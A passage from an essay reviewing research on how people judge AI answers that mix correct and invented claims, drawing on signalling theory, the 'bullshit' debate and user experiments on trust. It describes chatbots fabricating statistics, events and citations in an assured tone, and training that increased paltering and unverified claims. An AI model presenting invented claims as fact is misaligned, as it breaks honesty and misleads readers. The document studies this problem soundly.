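| 9 | 90% | −20 | 5 |
| 19 | 95% | −60 | −5 |

If using an invented claim loses the reader 1 point, the mixed answer is well worth using without flags, which add only a single point. If it loses them 19 points, even the unflagged claims are too risky. These flags improve the best available result only when the loss is between two thirds of a point and 14 points. Below that range, the reader should use every claim, flagged or not, and above it they should use none without checking. Whether an answer is good enough to use therefore depends on how much the reader would lose from its errors.

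The argument also assumes that the reader can judge claims only by their wording. Knowledge of the subject is also a signal, and it can be a strong one, as it was for Illingworth. Suppose the reader of the 20 claims recognises two of the inventions as false and never rejects a correct claim. Of the remaining 18 claims, 16 are correct, or just under 89%, and using them all still loses 2 points. If the reader recognises three, 16 of the remaining 17 are correct, and using them all gains 7 points. But people who know enough to do this often have the least need to ask.

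Even when the tone is the same throughout, a less expert reader may know which types of claim tend to be wrong. Errors cluster by topic, as with capitals and birthdays. Suppose 12 of the 20 claims are well-known background, one of them invented, and the other 8 are exact figures, dates and quotations, three of them invented. The background is then about 92% correct, so using it gains 2 points. The figures, dates and quotations are 62.5% correct, so the reader should check or drop them.

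All this assumes that the reader has the right base rate. A reader who believes that 95% of the claims are correct will expect to gain 10 points by using all 20 claims, but will lose 20 points instead. Bayes' rule can't correct this mistake, because wording with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the reader's estimate unchanged. To correct it, the reader needs evidence from outside the answer, such as test results on similar questions.

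### When every claim has to be right

In the example, the reader could use some claims and leave others. But a computer program, a legal argument or a schedule of medicines may fail because of one mistake, so the reader needs to know the probability that all the claims are correct.

If an answer has 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is

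$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

About 64% of such answers contain at least one error. Yet each claim is above the 90% threshold, and a reader who could use the claims separately would gain 10 points on average. A reader can therefore consistently accept every claim in an answer and believe that the answer probably contains a mistake. For 20 independent claims to have a 90% chance of all being correct, each would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

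Real errors are not independent. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name may get half a biography wrong at once. If each answer contains 20 claims and 95% of all claims are correct, the errors could all fall in 5% of the answers, leaving the other 95% entirely correct. They could also be spread evenly, one per answer, leaving no answer entirely correct. Claim-level accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole answer is safe to use.

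### Pooling, lemons and cheap talk

In "The Market for Lemons" (1970), the economist George Akerlof studied this kind of problem in used cars, whose owners know whether they are good while buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $4,000. If three in four cars were good, buyers would pay up to $8,500 and good cars would stay on the market.

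A reader who rejects all 20 claims is in a similar position to Akerlof's buyers, because the bad items lower the value of the good ones and the proportion of bad items determines whether anyone trades. The comparison is imperfect because car owners can leave a market, while correct claims stay in the answer. But the effort to get claims right might disappear. If readers can't tell correct claims from incorrect ones, a company that spends more on accuracy earns nothing extra from any particular answer, though it may still gain from a good reputation or good test results.

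Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a signal can separate good from bad. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and employers can't tell which is which. Getting $y$ years of education costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ years and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers don't study as long as $2 - y^* < 1$, and the more productive ones do as long as $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Because education costs the less productive workers more, any requirement between 1 and 2 years separates the two groups, even if education teaches them nothing useful.

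When a signal is no harder for unreliable senders to send than for reliable ones, everyone can send it. Economists call it *pooling* when every type of sender sends the same message, leaving the receiver to rely on the base rate. Assured prose allows pooling because a model can write "the effect was 27%" just as easily when the number is invented. This doesn't require a motive to deceive. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis studied signalling games in which sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, and even these have a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender always sends one signal and the receiver learns nothing. A model acquires its uniform voice from training rather than by choosing a strategy, but the effect on the reader is the same.

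In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed *cheap talk*, meaning messages that take no effort or expense to send, bind nobody and can't be verified. They found that such messages can carry information if the sender's interests are close enough to the receiver's, but that the information becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

Their standard example can describe a confidence marker. Suppose an assistant's confidence in its claims is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the company behind it would like readers to be 10 points more confident than they should be. An exact percentage wouldn't be credible, because the company would raise every number and readers would learn to discount it. Two grades can be credible, with "low" for confidence below 30% and "high" for everything above. Readers would take "low" to mean about 15% and "high" to mean about 65%. If the assistant is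 20% confident, the company would like readers to think 30%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the company has no reason to exaggerate. If it wanted readers to be 25 or more points too confident, readers would learn nothing even from two grades.

In this model, the company chooses each message freely. If a fixed method produces the marker instead, the company can't adjust it claim by claim, and readers can judge the method by its past results. They would still need someone to publish those results and test whether the method has changed.

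A penalty for being wrong can also make a signal credible. Suppose a company earns 1 extra point for each claim it guarantees and loses 10 points for each guaranteed claim that turns out to be false. Guaranteeing a claim then raises the company's expected score only if $10(1-p) < 1$, so the claim must be more than 90% likely to be correct. The company then has good reason to guarantee only the claims that the reader in the worked example should accept, if it can identify them. Citations can work similarly, because anyone who opens the source can expose a false one. If nobody opens the sources, an invented citation is no more likely to be penalized than a real one.

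### What a plain statement implies

In ordinary conversation, people learn something from an assured tone. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation and listed maxims that speakers normally follow. Under his *maxim of quality*, speakers should try to say what is true and avoid saying anything they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

Listeners rely on this to work out more than the words state. A driver who has run out of petrol and hears that there is a garage round the corner will assume that it is open as far as the speaker knows. Similarly, someone who hears an unqualified statement usually assumes that the speaker has some evidence for it. In Grice's example, someone wants to know where a friend lives and hears "somewhere in the South of France". The reply is less precise than the question required, which suggests that the speaker doesn't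 know the town. A speaker who made up a town would give a more informative answer but would break the maxim of quality. A model does the same when it fills a gap with an invented detail.

Uniform presentation can therefore mislead readers as well as leave them uninformed. Suppose people speak plainly about 90% of the claims they have good evidence for but only 20% of those they are guessing at. Plain wording from a person then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A reader who treats an assistant's wording the same way will turn odds of 4 to 1 into 18 to 1, or nearly 95%. That is above the 90% threshold, so they will accept all 20 claims in the worked example and lose 20 points. Their reasoning is correct, but they have applied to an assistant a rule that holds for people. Experiments are needed to establish whether readers actually do this.

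It is debatable whether the maxim applies to a program. Only a speaker with beliefs can break a rule about what it believes. The requirement for adequate evidence is easier to apply. We can ask whether a system had a document or other source that supported its claim, even if we haven't decided whether the system believes anything.

### Is the whole answer "bullshit"?

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that people should stop describing a model's false statements as hallucinations and regard all of its output as "bullshit". They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Frankfurt remarks that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*,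 so by this definition a correct answer can be bullshit too.

Frankfurt also thought that bullshitters try to deceive their audience about what they are doing, which seems to require intentions. Hicks and his colleagues therefore distinguish *hard bullshit*, which requires an intention to deceive in this way, from *soft bullshit*, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because it either has no intentions at all or intends only to produce text that seems human. Its output might also be hard bullshit if we count the purpose its designers built it for as an intention.

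The idea has spread widely. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes several uses of it in the journal *AI & Society*, including Sparrow and Flenady's argument that universities adopting AI writing tools risk making indifference to truth part of the institution. But even if the charge is correct, a reader can't tell from it which claims to use. Hicks and his co-authors accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance. If 16 of an answer's 20 claims are true, its base rate is 80% whatever we call the process that produced it, and the reader with a 50% threshold should still use it.

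Philosophers have also questioned whether "bullshit" is the right term. According to *Chatbot apologies* (2025), the charge "doesn't stick" in Frankfurt's exact sense, though a broader definition could make it stick. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that models resemble bullshitters but points out that a model can be indifferent to what it says only if it can say things. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. If a model lacks intentions, it may not be saying anything in the relevant sense either.

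Fisher therefore replaces the mental attitude with a procedure. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a factual question with a claim whose truth the system hasn't assessed. For example, in October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT set it in the summer of 1992 and described Major emerging soaked and smiling. In November, ChatGPT answered the same question by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher doesn't know what caused the change, and she notes that other users could still get false accounts. She uses the case to show what a system might do if it checked its claims before answering and removed or flagged the doubtful ones. A system would also avoid the charge of bullshitting if it retrieved a statement from an outside source instead of generating it freely.

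This version suits mixed answers better, because a system might assess some claims and not others. But it has two weaknesses as a guide for readers. Fisher doesn't require the sources to be good or the result to be true, so a system that checked a claim about bees powering computers against the satirical article would pass. And a system with access to sources may not check its claims against them. Even with search, GPT-5.2 often misstated the papers it cited.

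Another reply is to judge the text rather than the process that produced it. Wyatt, in *Output first*, builds on an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan, who argue that developers have trained some models for correctness and that these models appear to track the truth at least partly. They also object that Hicks and his co-authors treat models too much like people, and that their definition counts every output as bullshit. Wyatt compares two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws in its arguments that the author had missed. It seems strange to call both outputs bullshit.

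Wyatt proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. By this test, the invented articles are bullshit and the review isn't. He calls a process "bullshitting" if it produces bullshit more often than not. If we count only the invented claims in the 20-claim answer as bullshit, the process that produced it is not bullshitting, because four in 20 is well under half. This seems closer to how people use the word, but it doesn't help the reader find the four. Wyatt had to search for the five articles to learn that they didn't exist.

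In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) rejects the claim that models are inherently indifferent to truth. He compares them to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later adjustments. The comparison is fair within limits, but a navigator can correct a compass reading using a chart that gives the difference between magnetic and true north at each place. Someone reading an answer that mixes supported and invented claims usually has no comparable way to correct for the model's errors on that topic.

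The label may be more useful for particular faults than for everything a model writes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures four of them: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It reports that training on human feedback consistently increased all four. The increase in weasel words is a reason to doubt that a more cautious tone will fix uniform presentation. A vague "may" or "some experts believe" looks like a confidence marker, but if a model adds such phrases to correct and invented claims at the same rate, their likelihood ratio is 1 and readers can infer nothing from them beyond the base rate.

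## How people judge answers that carry no reliability signal

If an AI words all its claims the same way and readers have no other evidence, they should judge each claim by how often the system is right overall. In experiments, people tend instead to believe some answers more than others because of features such as length and a friendly tone, which are poor guides to accuracy. They also often overestimate how often the system is right.

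Fluency is hard to study separately because models write nearly everything fluently, but people mention something like it when they explain why they trust an answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes earlier research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them considered the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". An invented claim can also sound reasonable and make sense, as the 27% did in Illingworth's summary.

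### How much readers miss

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared what readers can tell from a model's prose with the model's internal confidence. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on ten subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. Newer models have replaced all three.

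For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence from the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these numbers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

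Readers did worse than the models on both calibration and discrimination. For GPT-3.5, calibration error was 10.4 points for the model and 26.4 for readers. AUC was 0.751 for the model and 0.589 for readers, which is not far above chance. The model's confidence was a fairly good indication of which answers were wrong, but its explanations conveyed little of this.

Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose them to cover a range of model confidence levels, which made them harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so even a participant who knew the model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy here. The harder questions don't explain the low AUC, which depends only on ranking.

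Participants who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to score above 50% on a topic had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Few participants had specialist knowledge, though, so the result may not apply to experts.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and expressed confidence. An explanation might begin "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", with "somewhat sure" or "sure" replacing "not sure" to express more confidence. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

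Participants were less confident in an answer when the explanation expressed doubt, and more confident when it was longer. The extra confidence in longer explanations was unwarranted, because the added length did not help participants recognise correct answers. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions. Both figures are low partly because the researchers had spread the three levels of confidence across questions without regard to whether the answers were right.

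They then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They did not build such a system and give it to people. Instead, they went back to the ratings from the second experiment and kept only those where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Both gaps between model and reader narrowed for all three models:

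| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Readers, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was 20.3 points and their AUC was 0.649, which is a smaller improvement. A third experiment with 81 people and more varied expressions of doubt gave similar results. The experiments did not test how people would respond to an assistant whose wording they could learn to rely on over time.

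Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own choices more accurate. In the multiple-choice tasks, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A participant who rightly doubted an answer still had to pick a better one, and few knew enough to do so. Doubt is more useful to someone who can look things up, because they know what to check.

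### Explanations for people who cannot solve the problem

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that when a model explains an answer it has already given, it produces text that fits that answer, so the explanation sounds assertive whether or not the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who have little other information for judging an answer.

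The researchers recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five groups, and gave everyone eight problems based on a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had studied enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they chose the problems so that half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

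One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table shows how much more often each group accepted right answers than wrong ones:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
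| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments raised people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They also separated right from wrong as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results support only part of the paper's conclusion, which is that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's ability to tell the difference.

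Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The answer-only group did worst on this measure too, at 47.3%, while the other groups had between 40.9% and 43.9%. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the same limits applied to every group. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the four-point rise with one-sided arguments and the seven-point fall with arguments on both sides could easily be due to chance.

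Explanations may have been more useful here than in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues because someone who has studied algebra can sometimes find a faulty step in a calculation, while an explanation of a historical fact offers less to check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study of general-knowledge questions by Kim and others, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

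Participants' sense of whether an explanation had helped did not reliably indicate whether they had judged the answer correctly. When they found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They rated one-sided arguments most helpful, although a different model had written these afterwards, so the arguments could not show how R1 had reached its answer.

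Knowing the particular answer improved people's judgments much more than feeling helped did. In the answer-only group, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80.0% of R1's answers correctly. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly, which is close to chance.

### Conversational and friendly answers

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that people judged false information more credible when it came from a more conversational chatbot. The 477 participants believed they were trying a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a list and received false information from a more or a less conversational version of the chatbot. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news article about the study, gives the example of a claim that ginger can be more effective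 than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

The reason for this effect is less clear. According to the journal abstract, a conversational manner makes people less likely to think of the chatbot as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. In an earlier conference abstract, also based on 477 participants, Liao and Sundar instead attribute the effect to a sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone. Both explanations are plausible, but the change suggests that we should be more confident in the effect than in its cause.

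Yazan and colleagues found a related effect with a friendly tone. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. A neutral chatbot wrote the original answers, and a warm version added emojis and emotional language, starting with "Amazing question!", but kept the facts the same. Participants agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. They also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm (4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm one), so a fairly small difference in perceived warmth was enough to affect their answers.

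### Checking as a habit

Participants in that experiment could consult other sources, as people can in everyday life. A button opened a web search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. These records are better evidence than asking people whether they checked, because they may forget or prefer not to say.

Overreliance persisted even though checking took only a click. Some participants checked regardless of the question, often because they wrongly assumed the questions were too difficult for the chatbot, while others never felt a need to question its answers. Whether participants checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they trusted chatbots in general, and less on the answer. We might expect this if answers contain few clues about which ones need checking. But Yazan and colleagues measured general trust after the task, so the task may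 have influenced the trust participants reported.

They also removed participants who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in less than five minutes. This is a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it may also have excluded some who trusted the chatbot. Unquestioning reliance could therefore be more common than they found.

Checking didn't always help. Participants who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The design may partly explain this, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, though people also encounter such results outside the laboratory. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

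A built-in tool might make checking easier. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button that showed whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer. Some had to click it before continuing, and others could choose whether to click. Nearly half of those who could choose clicked it, according to McVerry, and people who used the button found the false information less credible.

Comparing people who chose to click the button with those who did not could exaggerate its benefit, since people who already doubted the answer may be more likely to click. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who had it used it. A more serious limit is that every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if the button would have made people doubt true answers too.

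### Small inventions and general warnings

Many assistants display a general warning that they can make mistakes. The warning applies equally to every claim, so it can't show readers which ones are wrong. It might still make readers think harder and use what they already know, or it might make them doubt true and false answers alike.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 419 people in the United States. They had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write three answers to each of 54 questions: one true, one with a minor invention and one with a major invention. For example, the true answer to one question said that the Sun looks white from space. The minor invention changed this to "a pale violet hue", and the major one said the Sun was bright green and called its colour a closely guarded secret of space agencies. Each participant saw six answers of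 each kind and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half also saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Minor inventions | Major inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| With warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief only in false answers, which suggests that it made people think harder. Simple distrust would have lowered their ratings of true answers too. But the effect was small. With the warning, people detected 32% of minor inventions, up from 25%, and 57% of major ones, up from 48%.

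The warning also had little effect on what people did with the answers. With it, they disliked false answers more often but were about as likely to like or share them.

The participants may have had an easier task than real readers. Nahar and colleagues produced the false versions by instructing ChatGPT to add fabrications, and the wording sometimes hinted at which claims were false. The claim about a violet Sun included the word "Surprisingly", and the one about a green Sun included "recent revelations". Invented claims in ordinary answers may not contain such clues, so people might detect fewer of these claims, and a warning might have less effect.

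Later results are less encouraging. One group in Liao and Sundar's experiment saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and it did not reduce their trust. Prominence and repetition may explain the difference, since Nahar and colleagues showed a full sentence with each of 18 answers, while this group saw an icon with a single answer. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bo and others in which several ways of discouraging overreliance reduced it but did not improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also became warier of correct answers.

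### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys measure how many people trust AI answers, but not how often they act on them. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots and other sources. Between 63.0% and 70.8% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, but only 15.6% to 24.4% trusted them "very much". On personal relationships, 37.6% trusted them at least somewhat.

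People trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media. They trusted experts and online search more than chatbots on every topic, and friends and family more on every topic except climate change.

Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots on a topic were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more, and a single survey can't separate the two. Three quarters of weekly users said they don't change the tone of a chatbot's answers, so most of them get the default tone that developers choose.

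These figures probably overstate trust in the population as a whole. The sample matched the UK by age, gender and region, but it came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Of these respondents, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. If people who use chatbots trust them more than non-users do, having too many users in the sample would raise the figures.

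The survey measured trust, not reliance, and stated trust may be a poor guide to what people do. Enock and Margetts point out that someone may use a chatbot they trust enough instead of a more trusted source that is harder to reach. People may also choose an answer they distrust, as in the multiple-choice experiment, where few knew enough to pick a better one. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the false health advice, which doesn't show that anyone would have replaced chemotherapy with ginger.

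### Outside the laboratory

Participants in laboratory experiments see far more errors than most people encounter in everyday use. Half the answers were wrong in the studies by Palod and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, two thirds in Nahar's, and all of them in Liao and Sundar's. Yazan and colleagues had wanted to use questions from an existing collection that chatbots had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. A person who accepts nearly everything will do badly in such an experiment but might do reasonably well with everyday questions. However, someone who seldom notices errors may stop looking for them.

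Most of the experiments also asked participants to judge whether each answer was right, which in effect instructed them to be suspicious. Few people make that judgment explicitly when they ask an assistant about a train or a tax form. The questions came from researchers, so participants had less reason to care about the answers and probably knew less about the topics than if they had asked their own questions. The stakes were also low. Palod and colleagues' participants lost the same $0.25 bonus for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting a right one, which puts their threshold for accepting an answer at a 50% chance that it was right. These experiments don't show whether people become stricter when they have more to lose.

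Participants in these studies judged each answer as a whole, even when it contained a true explanation with one false detail. None of the studies asked people to find the invented claims in a long answer that was mostly correct. Someone who rates such an answer three out of five may have found the false detail or may just be unsure about the whole answer. To understand how people judge mixed answers, we would need to know which claims each reader accepts and which they check.

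Most experiments last less than an hour, while people may use an assistant for years. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a month-long study in which 67 participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with an AI system and then judged new items alone. They did 21% better on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance had fallen by 15.3%. The study is small and concerns news rather than the AI's own claims, but it raises the possibility that regular help from an assistant leaves people less able to judge information without it.

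## What happens to trust when a false claim is found

When Sam Illingworth recognised that the 27% was invented, he could have doubted the rest of that summary, Claude's summaries of research papers in general, or everything Claude writes. A person can have any one of these doubts without the others, so an experiment on trust in a whole system may reveal little about how people treat the rest of an answer.

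How far the doubt should spread depends on how errors cluster. Suppose 90% of an assistant's claims are correct. If errors are independent, finding one leaves every other claim in the answer at 90%. But suppose three quarters of its answers are 98% correct and the remaining quarter are only 66% correct, which also averages 90%. A reader checks one claim at random and finds it false. The weaker answers contain 85% of all false claims, so the reader is probably looking at one of them. The chance that any other claim in the answer is correct is now

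$$0.85 \times 0.66 + 0.15 \times 0.98 \approx 0.71$$

The same reasoning applies to topics, if a model is much weaker on some than on others. How much an error should lower trust in the whole system depends on how many claims the reader has already checked. Someone who has checked 200 claims and found 180 correct should hardly react to one more error, which lowers the success rate from 90% to 89.6%. Someone who has checked only four claims has much less evidence to weigh against the error.

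### The rest of the same answer

No published experiment seems to have shown readers a false claim in a factual answer and then measured how much they believed each of the other claims. The closest, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), studied explanations of moral judgements. Each of the 800 participants saw an image, a short text describing a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers had edited some explanations to leave out a step, add a contradiction, or add a detail found in neither the image nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

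| Explanation | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

An invented detail lowered agreement by 0.83 points and trust by 1.01, so doubt spread beyond the detail itself. These averages include the third of participants who didn't report an error. If an invented detail has no effect on people who miss it, noticing one lowered agreement by roughly 1.6 points and trust by roughly 2.

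Park and colleagues conclude that people often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely correlated, and people who reported errors gave lower ratings for both. But the same pattern would appear if people noticed an error and then lowered all their ratings. Trust also fell after an invented detail, which shows that flaws mattered on average.

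Phrases such as "it is evident that" reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but hardly changed agreement or trust. An assured tone may therefore keep readers from noticing the errors that would have made them more careful.

Participants had reason to doubt the verdict, because the faulty explanation was the argument for it. The claims in a biography depend less on each other. A wrong birth date is some reason to doubt a wedding date but very little reason to doubt the person's nationality. Participants could also compare the explanation with the image, and the researchers asked them directly about errors. A better test for mixed answers would give two groups the same long, mostly correct answer, tell one group which claim is false, and ask both groups to rate the other claims.

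### Similar questions and the whole system

Researchers have more evidence on how errors affect trust in later answers. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which people played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Participants saw a question, the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

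On ordinary questions, right answers had 45% to 85% confidence and wrong ones had 20% to 55%, so the confidence figures were informative. The control group saw 60 of these questions. The other group saw 10, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. After the five errors, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group. Right answers with low confidence did less damage than confident errors.

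In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Decisions correct after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error could be due to chance. Five errors clearly lowered bets, and more errors did not lower them further. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet less.

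Dhuliawala and colleagues treat this slow recovery as damage because it reduced what participants earned. From a participant's point of view, though, some of the caution was justified. In the control group, every answer with more than 70% confidence was right. Participants who had just seen the five errors would, on average, have seen about 2.6 right answers and 5 wrong ones in that range. By the end of the game, they would have seen about 14 right and 5 wrong, or 74% correct, and they had no way of knowing that the fault had gone away. This record gave them no reason to bet less on answers with 55% to 70% confidence, which were always right.

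The researchers also tested whether distrust spreads from one type of question to another. They mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People did distinguish between the types, but more than half of the loss carried over to the type without confident errors. The researchers made the distinction easy by labelling every question as trivia or mathematics. Chatbot users have to work out for themselves whether an invented statistic reflects a problem with statistics, with medicine or with long answers.

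Doubt about one AI system can spread to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" experiment in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. It also cites a study of harmful behaviour in which people who had watched one AI extended their distrust to AI systems in general, and did so more strongly than people who had watched a human. Whether this wider distrust is a mistake depends on what the systems have in common. Chatbots from different companies are trained on similar text and have similar incentives to guess, so a claim invented by one is some evidence that the others invent claims too.

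### How serious the error is and when it comes

Errors in the betting game differed in confidence but not in consequences. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied the consequences and timing of errors. It tested an image classifier rather than a chatbot, so participants judged labels on pictures, without prose that might persuade them. The 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw 14 images. The classifier either made no mistakes or flagged something harmless as dangerous once, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

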